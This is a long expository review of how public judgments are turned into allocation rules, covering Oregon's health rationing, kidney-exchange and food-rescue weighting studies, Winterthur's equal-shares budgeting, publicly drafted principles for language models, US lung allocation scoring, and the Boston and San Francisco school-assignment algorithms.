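On a third view, some rules are unjust however openly or democratically people make them, because they deny someone equal standing. Fleck accepts a version of this view in his later work, where, according to Daniels, he holds that democratic decisions about rationing must respect basic principles such as fair equality of opportunity. The federal objection to Oregon's use of quality of life also treated equality as a limit on what the public could choose. The disagreement is over how much such limits rule out.

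Badano thinks they rule out a lot. He draws on Rawls's argument about the *separateness of persons*. One person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because she gets the gain herself. Cost-effectiveness analysis applies the same reasoning to a whole population, so small gains to many people can outweigh one patient's large loss, even though nothing compensates her for it.

He suggests replacing the relevance condition with *full acceptability*, under which decision-makers should look for reasons that all reasonable people could accept if they each wanted to find terms acceptable to the others. Since every decision about scarce resources disappoints someone, decision-makers should choose the decision that is most acceptable to the person who finds it least acceptable. To find it, they compare patients' claims two at a time, without adding them up.

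With the invented numbers above, the woman's claim to a gain of 0.2 is stronger than any single sinusitis patient's claim to 0.05, so she comes first however many sinusitis patients there are. Full acceptability would also raise doubts about Oregon's real formula. Suppose two patients would suffer equally without treatment and benefit equally from it, but one treatment is in a category weighted 75 and the other in a category weighted 20. It is difficult to explain to the second patient why her claim is only about a quarter as strong.

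The approach has trouble with Fleck's cancer example, though. The transplant gives one woman a 5 percent chance of survival, while screening gives each of the 150 women a 4.7 percent chance (7 in 150) of being saved. If we compare the women one at a time, the woman with cancer has the slightly stronger claim, even though screening would save seven lives and the transplant would save an average of 0.05.

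Philosophers who favour pairwise comparison have replies to such cases. Badano cites Alex Voorhoeve, who allows decision-makers to add up weaker claims if they are strong enough to be relevant next to the strongest. That would favour screening, since 4.7 percent is very close to 5. But someone then has to decide how close a weaker claim must be to count, and people who care equally about equal standing may disagree about that too. Badano presents full acceptability as a direction for research and leaves open whether it would work as a complete method.

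### Wong's proposal for algorithms

In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong applies Daniels and Sabin's conditions to software that makes or guides important decisions. His main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were more likely than white people to have received a medium or high risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending regardless of race.

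Both statements can be true. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another. The program flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 12 reoffend. In both groups, 60 percent of the flagged people reoffend. But the program wrongly flags 40 percent of the people in the first group who would not reoffend (20 of 50), and 10 percent in the second (8 of 80). When groups reoffend at different rates, a program can't equalise both the share of flagged people who reoffend and the rates of error, except in unrealistic cases such as perfect prediction.

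Wong concludes that choosing a measure of fairness is a political decision about whose interests come first, much like deciding which patients to treat. He keeps Daniels and Sabin's framework but makes it stricter. Developers would have to explain in plain language what an algorithm does and which groups gain or lose from it, and using it without that explanation would be illegitimate. He also adopts Badano's full acceptability, so developers would have to justify their choice to the people it harms most and revise it as new evidence appeared. Public regulators would enforce these requirements on private companies.

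A public vote would not be enough. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues let people vote on which facts about a person an algorithm could fairly use, then designed the algorithm to match. Wong objects that counting votes involves no exchange of reasons. The same objection applies to Oregon's telephone survey, in which respondents scored life in a wheelchair but were never asked to justify the score to a wheelchair user.

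Wong admits that his framework is incomplete. Public deliberation can favour people who are good at formal argument, and pressure to agree can silence those who see things differently, so he suggests including storytelling and other ways of speaking. He leaves open which methods of deliberation would work. He also borrows full acceptability along with its unsolved problems, including when many weaker claims should outweigh one strong one.

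Other critics doubt that the choice between fairness measures deserves so much attention. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues that algorithmic fairness needs a different method because the current one concentrates on mathematical definitions of a fair decision. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, writes that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with its effects on people, which depend heavily on the organisation that uses it.

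Oregon's history supports Narayanan. In the 1990s a patient's chance of getting a treatment below the funding line depended on whether she belonged to a health plan or her doctor billed the state directly. Even a fair debate about the ranking would not have removed that difference.

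## How can public judgments be turned into weights and rules for a machine?

When Oregon's formula put a treatment in the wrong place, a commissioner could move it by hand. A program that makes thousands of decisions with nobody checking each one needs its weights or instructions in advance. Researchers have fitted weights to people's choices, asked people to set the weights of a formula themselves, and trained language models on principles the public helped write.

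### Scores from choices

A pairwise comparison is easier to answer than the ratings in Oregon's telephone survey, because it only asks which of two patients should come first. The usual way to turn the answers into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each patient a score *p* and predicts how often people will choose patient *i* over patient *j*:

probability of choosing *i* = *pᵢ* ÷ (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*)

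A patient with twice another's score should therefore win two comparisons out of three.

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 100 people compare three imaginary patients, A, B and C. The best-fitting scores are 1.00 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C.

| Comparison | People who chose the first patient | Prediction from the scores |
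|---|---|---|
| A or B | 63 | 1.00 ÷ 1.57 = 64% |
| A or C | 72 | 1.00 ÷ 1.40 = 71% |
| B or C | 58 | 0.57 ÷ 0.97 = 59% |

Only the ratios between scores matter, so the analyst can fix A at 1 and adjust the other two. Adjusting two scores can't match all three results exactly, but it can match each patient's total number of wins. For example, A won 135 of her 200 comparisons, and the formula predicts 135.

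A Bradley-Terry score measures how widely people share a preference, not how strongly they hold it. Suppose 95 people out of 100 would put one patient just ahead of another because she has waited a week longer. The formula gives her 19 times the other patient's score, although nobody thinks her life is 19 times as important.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Someone who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to give one but isn't a match. In a kidney exchange, two or more of these patient-donor pairs swap donors, and software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets may tie, and the choice between them determines who gets a kidney. Freedman and colleagues note that exchanges often prioritise patients using weights that a committee sets in an opaque, ad hoc way. They wanted to see whether the weights could be based on the public's judgments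 instead.

The researchers first asked 100 American online workers which facts about a patient an allocation policy should consider. Age came up most often, though the question had mentioned it as an example. Behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, came second, and general health came third. The researchers combined these three factors into eight imaginary patients and had another 289 people choose between the patients in each of the 28 possible pairs.

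| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other illness | Score | Predicted share choosing this patient over the top one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 1.000 | – |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 19% |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.103 | 9% |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 0.070 | 7% |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 3% |
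| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | 2% |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.011 | 1% |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | Under 1% |

Respondents counted heavy drinking against a patient more than they counted a past cancer. They may have thought that drinkers do worse after a transplant, or that drinkers deserve a kidney less, but their choices alone don't show which. The difference matters because in 1992 federal lawyers objected when Oregon refused liver transplants to people with alcoholic cirrhosis. The researchers left race out of the comparisons because most people had rejected it as a factor. That precaution doesn't guard against prejudices that most respondents share.

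The scores only break ties. The program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, treating all patients equally. It then picks the solution with the highest total score from those that reach this number. Freedman and colleagues limited the scores in this way because nobody in the survey had chosen between different numbers of patients, such as two of one kind or three of another.

In simulations of five years of matching, the old and new programs both found kidneys for about 62 percent of patients. The old program treated the eight patient types alike, while the new one matched the highest-priority type nearly twice as often as the lowest. Almost all of the difference was among patient-donor pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Other pairs had enough chances to match that priority hardly mattered.

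The researchers then replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) in the same order, and the results barely changed. This is reassuring because the scores don't measure how much people care, but it holds only when the scores are used to break ties. If the program could weigh the number of patients against their scores, the original scores would make it save one patient of the top type instead of four of the second type, since 4 × 0.236 is less than 1, while the evenly spaced scores would make it save the four. Oregon's first formula had a similar problem when it traded one life against many small cures.

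Pooling everyone's answers also hides disagreement. A 70-year-old who rarely drank and has no other illness scores 0.070, and a 30-year-old heavy drinker with a past cancer scores 0.036. By the formula, about a third of people would choose the younger patient, but the program chooses the older one in every tie between them. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) also raises this problem for the top-ranked patients.

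Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They thought patients, donors and doctors should take part first, with expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone whose cancer is in remission.

### A model for each person

Another approach keeps each person's judgments separate and combines them by voting. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers handled more than 100 donations on a busy day and tended to pick recipients they remembered. As a result, 20 percent of the organisations got 70 percent of the donations.

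Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations each built a model of where they thought donations should go. They began by making 40 to 50 choices between two recipients, which differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how recently each had received food. Software fitted weights to each person's answers. Most participants then also wrote their own scoring rule, and 15 of them compared the two models on new cases. Ten preferred the model the software had learned, and five preferred their own rule. One of the five kept his rule even though it predicted 76 percent of his choices and the learned model predicted 90 percent, because he thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

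For each donation, every model ranks all possible recipients, and the program combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. If one voter ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then A gets 2 points, B gets 3 and C gets 1, so B wins. A dispatcher sees the twelve highest-scoring recipients, with an explanation of how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

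All but one participant thought a voter's influence should depend on their role. On average, they gave 46 percent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Because only three staff members took part, each staff member had about five times as many votes as a recipient organisation.

Lee and colleagues ran the combined model on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. On the Gini index, where 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means one gets them all, the dispatchers' choices scored 68 and the model's scored 42. Choosing at random would have scored 32. The model also sent more food to poorer areas, and its median trip was slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. This is good evidence that the charity could be fairer without driving further,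 although the simulation included only some of the constraints dispatchers face.

The people who ate the food had no vote. Pantry and shelter staff spoke for them because, the researchers explained, these clients rarely knew where the food came from and the charity had no contact details for them. Nearly all the participants were white. Oregon's community meetings had similar gaps in representation.

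Participants generally trusted the result more because they had helped make it. Seeing how others would decide can build confidence, but it can also reveal a real conflict of values. One volunteer trusted the charity less afterwards because she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her.

### Setting the weights before the results

Oregon's Commission chose its 2006 category weights largely because they produced an order its members found appropriate. A committee in the Swiss city of Winterthur instead fixed its weights before it had any proposals to judge. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes how 38 residents distributed about 380,000 Swiss francs to local cultural projects. Yang helped design the method, and Scheurer works for the foundation that provides the money.

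The city drew 250 residents by lot. Of these, 42 agreed to take part, and four later dropped out. In November 2024 the participants agreed on eight aims, which they called impact fields, and each divided 15 points among them online. Curiosity and learning received 19 percent of the weight, community and connection 18, and tradition and history 6. Participants also voted on how much of the money should be allocated by these shared aims and how much by their personal votes. Answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, but the average was almost exactly half, so they split the money evenly. The call for proposals listed the eight aims, so applicants knew what the committee wanted.

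On decision day in March 2025, small groups discussed the 121 proposals and gave points to those that best served each aim. Afterwards, each resident could give 20 points to the proposals they personally preferred.

The program treats each aim and each resident as a buyer with a budget. Suppose, in round numbers, that the curiosity aim has 36,000 francs, each resident has 5,000, and a puppet show costs 8,000. Based on the points given to the show, the aim offers a quarter of its budget (9,000 francs) and two residents each offer 30 percent of theirs (1,500 francs). The offers total 12,000 francs, which is enough to fund the show. Since the show costs two-thirds of that total, each backer pays two-thirds of its offer, so the aim pays 6,000 francs and each of the two residents pays 1,000. The aim then has 30,000 francs left and the two residents have 4,000 each.

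The program keeps buying the affordable project with the strongest support until none is affordable. Voters who have paid for one project have less to spend on the next, so a large group can't take the whole budget. Each voter gets a receipt showing where the money went. The usual method in such votes funds the projects with the most points until the money runs out. In an earlier experiment with 180 Zurich students, *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023) found that participants thought the equal-shares principle behind the Winterthur method was fairer than the usual one.

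The Winterthur committee funded 43 projects at an average of 8,812 francs. The usual method would have funded 35 projects using only personal votes, or 33 using only group points. The committee's selection also matched the eight aims better, scoring 86 compared with about 70 for either alternative, although funding more projects helps raise that score. Both the purchasing rule and the mixture of votes differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

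Of the 32 residents who answered a survey, 30 were satisfied or fairly satisfied with their chance to take part, but several didn't understand the program. One said that some people hadn't realised that cheap projects needed fewer points. The organisers presented the results in a hurry at the end of a long day, which left residents little time to study them. Some residents also voted tactically. One stopped supporting personal favourites, and another ignored projects that seemed to have no chance.

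If the weights are fixed in advance, nobody can adjust them to favour a friend's theatre or to correct a result that looks absurd, as Oregon's did in 1990. This is probably a good trade-off for arts grants of a few thousand francs, but it would be much riskier for life-saving treatment.

### Principles for a language model

A language model can follow written instructions, so the public can give it principles instead of numbers. Anthropic, an AI company, trains its models with a list of principles that it calls a constitution. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it. The company then trains the model on the revised answers. In a later stage, a model picks which of two answers fits a principle better, and its choices guide further training.

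In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write such a list. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, kept statements that had support across different groups of opinion, and reworded them for training. About half the ideas in the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

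Anthropic then trained one small model on each list. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. The experiment showed that a company could train a model on public principles without making it less capable. However, the models are now long out of date, and Anthropic did not test them on allocating anything scarce.

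The bigger difficulty for allocation is that when participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, the organisers left both views out of the constitution. That is sensible for a chatbot, but a rule for sharing out medical care can't avoid such questions. The values from Oregon's community meetings had the same limitation.

In 2025 OpenAI, another AI company, compared public views with a document it had already written, its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contentious questions and explain their rankings. People largely agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and declined to change others. Such a comparison shows a company where its rules differ from public opinion, but the company still decides which differences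 to correct.

Lee and colleagues distinguish this kind of indirect participation, in which designers interpret what people say, from their own method, in which people's models vote on the outcome. They think indirect participation suits an organisation that wants advice while keeping control. A patient who is refused care could reasonably ask for more than indirect participation.

Language models can also be more uniform than the public. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how people and AI models chose between kidney patients, and found that people's choices varied while the models gave nearly the same answer every time. Uniformity is an advantage in a rule, because similar patients should get similar treatment. But when the public is split 60 to 40, a uniform model can favor the same side in every case. The study suggests training models further so that they reflect a wider range of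 morally plausible choices.

### When none of the options is good

Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, object to building rules from preferences at all when people have very unequal power. Their example is San Francisco, where from 2011 families ranked the city's schools and an algorithm gave each child a place as high on their family's list as it could. The city hoped for more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools. By 2018 the schools were still segregated, many families were unhappy, and the school board voted to redesign the system.

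Robertson and Salehi think the method made three mistaken assumptions. First, it assumed that families already had fixed preferences, but parents spent weeks touring some of the 72 elementary schools and relied on their friends' opinions. White, well-off parents told the researchers that their friends all wanted the same few schools. Second, it assumed that a ranking expressed everything a family needed, but a parent without a car might rank a school highly only because she could get there. Third, it assumed that satisfying individual preferences would be best for the city, but the schools would have stayed segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

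A council of African American parents wanted better schools in their own neighbourhoods, but the form gave them no way to ask for that. Similarly, a kidney survey can show which of two patients people would save, but not whether they would rather spend money on finding more donors.

Defenders can reply that their methods already partly meet this objection. Freedman and colleagues let members of the public suggest the factors, the Pittsburgh charity's partners could write their own rules, and the Winterthur residents debated what the money was for. Robertson and Salehi themselves accept that preferences can build trust when the people involved have fairly equal power, and cite the WeBuildAI study. They also suggest that families could weight features such as distance or language programmes and discuss which features to include. These changes let people say more about how to divide what exists,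 but a legislature, rather than a survey of preferences, has to decide the larger question of how much there should be to divide.

### Answers that change

All these methods also assume that people would give roughly the same answers next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this by repeating questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one hard case, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 and had waited seven. They also differed in weight, dependents and how much they could work afterwards. People departed from their usual answer to this question about 14 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent or less on easy questions, where nearly everyone agreed.

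People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so these seem to have been close calls rather than careless mistakes. Still, the changes considerably affected the fitted models. When the researchers fitted separate models to the same person's answers on different days, the models' predictions matched for about 80 percent of all possible pairs of patients. For an imaginary person who answered consistently, they matched for about 89 percent. That figure is below 100 only because 60 answers a session are too few to learn a rule perfectly.

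Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people and found that 6 to 20 percent of answers changed, depending on the question. Software was worst at predicting the answers of the people who changed theirs most. Models trained on one person at a time had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. In most of the tests, predictions for the least steady people also got worse over time.

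One reply is that a rule for the public doesn't need every individual to be steady. If as many people switch from one patient to the other as switch back, the total stays the same, and Boerstler and colleagues measured stability only in individuals. This is a better defense of pooled scores like Freedman's than of WeBuildAI, which counts a vote from each person's model on every donation, even if that person wavers. But *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) found that models of individuals predicted kidney choices better than a model of the whole group, so pooling can make predictions less accurate.

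It also helps that people waver mostly when the two patients seem about equally deserving to them, so whichever answer the software learns is close to what they believe. But a patient could still miss out on a kidney because of a nearly arbitrary answer, which is a good reason to use such weights only to break ties, as Freedman and colleagues did.

Some changes in people's answers follow a pattern. Many participants in the 2025 study relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. A designer should prefer their earlier answers if they were getting tired, but the later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that software can give recent choices more weight or allow for random error, but that choices alone don't show which correction is right, so they recommend asking people for their reasons.

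In the Pittsburgh study, one volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. He decided that size shouldn't count and answered a new set of questions with that in mind. A staff member cared most about travel time when she compared realistic cases, but put income and poverty first when she wrote a scoring rule. She eventually chose the model based on her cases because she thought it fitted the daily work better. If the researchers had used only one method, the values they recorded for her would have depended on which one they chose, and they would have had no reason to suspect it.

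## What happened when automated allocation based on public priorities was put into use?

The kidney surveys were never used to allocate kidneys, but since 9 March 2023 the United States has used a computer to rank patients for each donated lung by a score whose weights came partly from a public exercise. Boston and San Francisco used software to apply their stated priorities to schools, and both gave up their systems or voted to replace them.

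### A public exercise and a lung score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for allocating donor organs in the United States. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. Before 2023, the network's software sorted lung patients into groups. According to *Identical versus compatible blood typing*, patients with the donor's blood type at hospitals within 250 miles of the donor came first, and a medical score decided the order only within each group. A dying patient 251 miles away could therefore rank below a much healthier one 249 miles away. The network wanted to replace the groups with a single score, which meant deciding how much each factor should count.

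Staff first analysed thousands of past rankings to find the weights the old rules implied. UNOS, the contractor that ran the matching system, then used the analytic hierarchy process to let the committee and the community revisit those value judgments. In this method, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book, people compare factors two at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other.

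Suppose someone says that medical urgency matters twice as much as survival after the transplant, and survival three times as much as distance. To be consistent, she should say that urgency matters six times as much as distance, which gives weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent. If she says four times instead, the method has to find a compromise. One common way is to take the geometric mean of each factor's comparisons, counting its comparison with itself as 1:

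- urgency: ∛(1 × 2 × 4) = 2.00
- survival: ∛(½ × 1 × 3) = 1.14
- distance: ∛(¼ × ⅓ × 1) = 0.44

Dividing each by the total of 3.58 gives weights of 56, 32 and 12 percent.

Asking people to weight the factors directly is quicker than fitting weights to their choices between patients, but the question is more abstract. Someone who gives distance a fifth of the weight of urgency hasn't said how many miles should count as much as a month of life. The designers still have to choose how to convert miles into points, and that choice can matter more than the weight.

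The public exercise took place in August 2020 (OPTN, 2020). The network's lung committee discussed the trade-offs that October and then repeated the exercise itself. Valapour and colleagues report that after several rounds of analysis of the preferences in past rankings, the committee still wanted more work done before it settled the weights. The public influenced the score, but the results of the exercise were advisory, and the committee and the network's board made the final decision.

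People could also test weights with an online tool, while Oregonians at the 1990 community meetings had no such tool. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) describes how anyone could change the weights, watch the ranking change, and compare two patients.

The table gives the weights from 2023 and those that replaced them in May 2026, from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

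| Factor | Points from March 2023 | Points from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 14.17 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
| Has donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Distance from the donor | 10 | 15 |

For urgency, the 2023 formula was

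points = 25 × (25^(1 − *s*) − 1) ÷ 24

where *s* is the fraction of the next year that a patient would probably live through without a transplant. A patient who would live through half the year gets 25 × (5 − 1) ÷ 24 = 4.2 points, and only someone about to die gets close to 25.

For example, an adult with *s* = 0.5 gets 4.2 points for it, and another 20 because she would probably live through four-fifths of the five years after a transplant. She gets 5 points for having type O blood. Her antibodies rule out half of all donors and so does her height, which adds 0.9 points in total. If her hospital is 1,000 nautical miles from the donor, she gets 7.2 of the 10 points for distance, bringing her score to 37.3. A child with the same medical figures would score 57.3, so the decision to give children 20 points outweighs nearly every other factor.

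### Results and the blood-type correction

After one year, the lung transplant rate had risen 16 percent, from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting, according to HRSA's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent*. Over the same period, the rate at which patients died or became too ill for a transplant fell 29 percent, from 24 to 17. In 2024, the death rate among adults on the list was 16.2 per 100 patient-years, after what OPTN/SRTR call a modest decline over ten years in which the people waiting became older and sicker.

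The score probably contributed to the fall in deaths, since it removed boundaries that had kept very sick patients from nearby lungs. But these are before-and-after comparisons, and the supply of lungs was also growing. Surgeons performed 2,743 lung transplants in 2022 and about 3,340 in 2024, according to *Identical versus compatible blood typing* and *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*. Ranking patients can direct lungs to those who are sicker, but it can't explain most of the increase in transplants.

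At first, the score also gave patients with type O blood too few points, a fault that the online tool and the simulations had not prevented. These patients can normally accept lungs only from type O donors, whereas type O lungs can go to almost anyone. The old rules protected type O patients by putting matching blood types first, and the new score replaced that protection with points.

The network changed the blood-type scale on 27 September 2023, less than seven months after the launch, according to HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*. The new scale gave type O patients the full 5 points, type B 2.2, type A 0.3 and type AB none. At a meeting in October 2025, the lung committee was still looking for ways to raise the transplant rate for type O patients (OPTN, 2025).

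### The 2026 change in weights

The committee did not get to finish that work. In October 2025 HRSA reported that more organs had been going to patients out of order since the new score began. The organisations that recover organs sometimes skip down the list, for example to avoid losing a lung while several distant hospitals consider it. The board told the committee to simplify the logistics before doing anything more about blood type.

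The committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the score so soon. In simulations it had to run in a hurry, a distance weight above 15 percent was associated with more deaths on the waiting list. The committee voted nine to none, with three abstentions, to advise that if the board insisted on a change, the most responsible option was a weight of 15 percent and a new distance curve. The board adopted this as an emergency measure on 20 November 2025, by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025). The change took effect on 7 May 2026.

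The new curve makes raising a weight from 10 to 15 a much larger change than it sounds. Suppose a second patient is identical to the one described earlier, except that he would survive the next year without a transplant and his hospital is only 100 nautical miles from the donor. The network's formulas give the two patients these scores.

| | Distant patient, 2023 | Near patient, 2023 | Distant patient, 2026 | Near patient, 2026 |
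|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 4.2 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Survival after transplant | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Blood type | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Antibodies and height | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Distance | 7.2 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 13.2 |
| **Total** | **37.3** | **34.7** | **32.2** | **37.7** |

The sicker patient ranked first under the old score but ranks second under the new one. The 900 extra miles used to lower her score by 1.7 points and now lower it by 9.5, more than five times as much, although the weight rose by only half. Under the 2023 rule, she would have outranked him if she was expected to live fewer than about 257 of the next 365 days. The threshold is now about 97 days.

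Critics objected to both the evidence and the procedure. The professional society for heart and lung transplantation, ISHLT (2026), pointed out that out-of-order allocation of lungs had already returned to its level before the 2023 score, and that nobody had shown that the distance weight caused the earlier rise. It also noted that out-of-order allocation of livers and kidneys rose after those systems began to share organs more widely. That partly supports the board, because if wider sharing leads people to skip the list, giving distance more weight should reduce skipping. But it doesn't show that lungs still needed an emergency remedy in November 2025.

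According to RT Magazine, researchers in Cleveland simulated the amendment and found that it would displace nearly 24 percent of the highest-priority candidates and would have a greater effect on hard-to-match patients, such as those with type O blood. The amendment therefore probably hurt a group that the first version of the score had already put at a disadvantage.

The public could comment only after the change took effect. In response to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, a woman from Iowa who had travelled to Minnesota for her own transplant in 1999 said she feared for patients who live far from a major hospital. Neeraj Sinha, who works for a member institution of the network, first emphasised the harm to equity but then supported the heavier distance weight. He argued that giving priority to extremely ill patients encourages hospitals to let patients become that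 ill, and that reducing this incentive might save more lives in the long run. He accepted that deaths on the waiting list might rise for a time. His argument is plausible, but the simulations did not test it.

The amendment expires after a year unless the board makes it permanent. In late November 2026, the network's news page listed no decision on whether to make it permanent (HRSA, 2026).

Kidney allocation has not moved to continuous distribution. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* describes the kidney and pancreas committees' work on factors, curves and a first request for simulations. HRSA then told the network to pause this work until it had dealt with out-of-order allocation, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). No restart appears to have been announced since.

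### Boston's school start times

Boston Public Schools wanted teenagers to start school later, because research links sleep to better learning, and wanted more young children to be home before 4 p.m. It also wanted fairer start times across racial groups and lower transport costs. These aims conflict, because one bus can serve several schools in a morning only if they start at different times. Moving high schools later therefore means moving other schools earlier or paying for more buses. The district also knew from an earlier survey that parents at the same school wanted opposite things.

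In 2017 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won a competition to plan bus routes for Boston Public Schools. Its software assigned children to stops, joined the stops into routes and gave each route a bus. The software cut the fleet by 7 percent that summer, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. The district then used the team's work to find new school start times.

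The schedule released in early December 2017 changed start times at 105 of the 125 schools. It did very well on its main goal, as the share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. would have risen from 27 to over 94 percent, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). But start times at some schools would have moved by two hours or more, and some elementary schools would have opened at 7:15 a.m. Families saw their school's new time the same week the School Committee approved the plan.

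By 11 December, more than 5,300 people had signed a petition against the new start times (adamg, 2017, *Angry elementary-school parents to descend on School Committee meeting en masse*). One father told WHDH that a 2 p.m. dismissal would make it very hard for his wife to go back to work (*Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*). Parents also complained that earlier dismissals would leave them paying for after-school care. The district was therefore saving on buses partly by moving costs to families, and nothing suggests that the software counted those costs.

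The superintendent, Tommy Chang, defended the plan as fairer. GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes For Elementary Students* (2017) gives his figures for elementary children who started before 8 a.m.: 10 percent of white children, 27 percent of Latino children and 31 percent of black children. He was right that the new schedule would have removed this racial gap, but it would have done so by raising the share to just under half for every group, including the black and Latino children who were already the most likely to start early. Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times* reported that the Boston NAACP, a civil rights group, and others argued that the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour. Both sides could be right, because even with equal shares, an early start is a bigger problem for a parent who can't change her shifts or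 pay for childcare.

Chang withdrew the schedule on 22 December, about two weeks after its release. In a letter quoted in GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision To Change Start Times* (2017), he said it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

A parent at the School Committee meeting had said, "Your algorithm does not value our kids." Others blamed the officials who set the goals. In *Don’t blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* (2017), the local parents' group QUEST directed readers to a Boston Globe article of the same name and asked, "Why have algorithms been blamed for political decisions?" The designers later described the software as a success, saying that the district was still using it for bus routes and that it let officials see what a change of policy would involve.

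That defence is fair but incomplete. The program found a schedule that met the goals it was given, and officials could have added a limit on how far any school's start time moved. But a tool that shows a policy's consequences is most useful before anyone votes, and most Boston families learned the consequences too late to affect the vote.

### San Francisco's school assignment

After San Francisco's school board voted in 2018 to redesign its ranking-based assignment system, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi went through the district's policies, parents' accounts and elementary school applications to find out why it had failed. In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021) they identify four sets of values behind the system:

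- transparency, predictability and simplicity
- equity and diversity
- good schools
- community and continuity

The algorithm could serve these values only if families behaved as its designers assumed. For example, when a school had more applicants than places, children from neighbourhoods with low test scores had an advantage. Suppose a popular school has 60 places and 200 applicants, only 10 of them from those neighbourhoods. All 10 may get in, but the other 50 places will still go to children from elsewhere. The priority does not help a child whose parents never applied, perhaps because they heard about the school too late or had no way to get the child there.

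Families with time to tour schools and learn the rules therefore got more out of the system. Software can break ties in favour of disadvantaged children only if their families apply. SFUSD (2026), the city's school district, also found that the rules made life hard for the families they were supposed to help, who called the process complicated and unpredictable, the opposite of the first value on the list.

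Replacing the system has taken much longer than planned. In December 2020 the board voted to divide the city into zones and let families apply only to schools in their own zone, according to KALW's *San Francisco School Board Votes To Change Elementary School Assignment Policy* (2020). Each zone would have 10 to 12 schools, and the district would draw the boundaries to balance diversity, closeness to home and predictability. Drawing them proved hard, partly because they depended on how many children each school could take. In 2022 the district postponed the change to 2026–27. SFUSD's *April 2025 Update* (2025) then announced that the district would miss that date too.

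On 13 October 2026 the board voted for a different plan, which would guarantee every family a place at a school near home. Families could still apply to citywide programmes, such as language programmes. The final vote is due on 13 April 2027, and the first children would enter under the new rules in 2028–29, ten years after the vote to redesign the old system.

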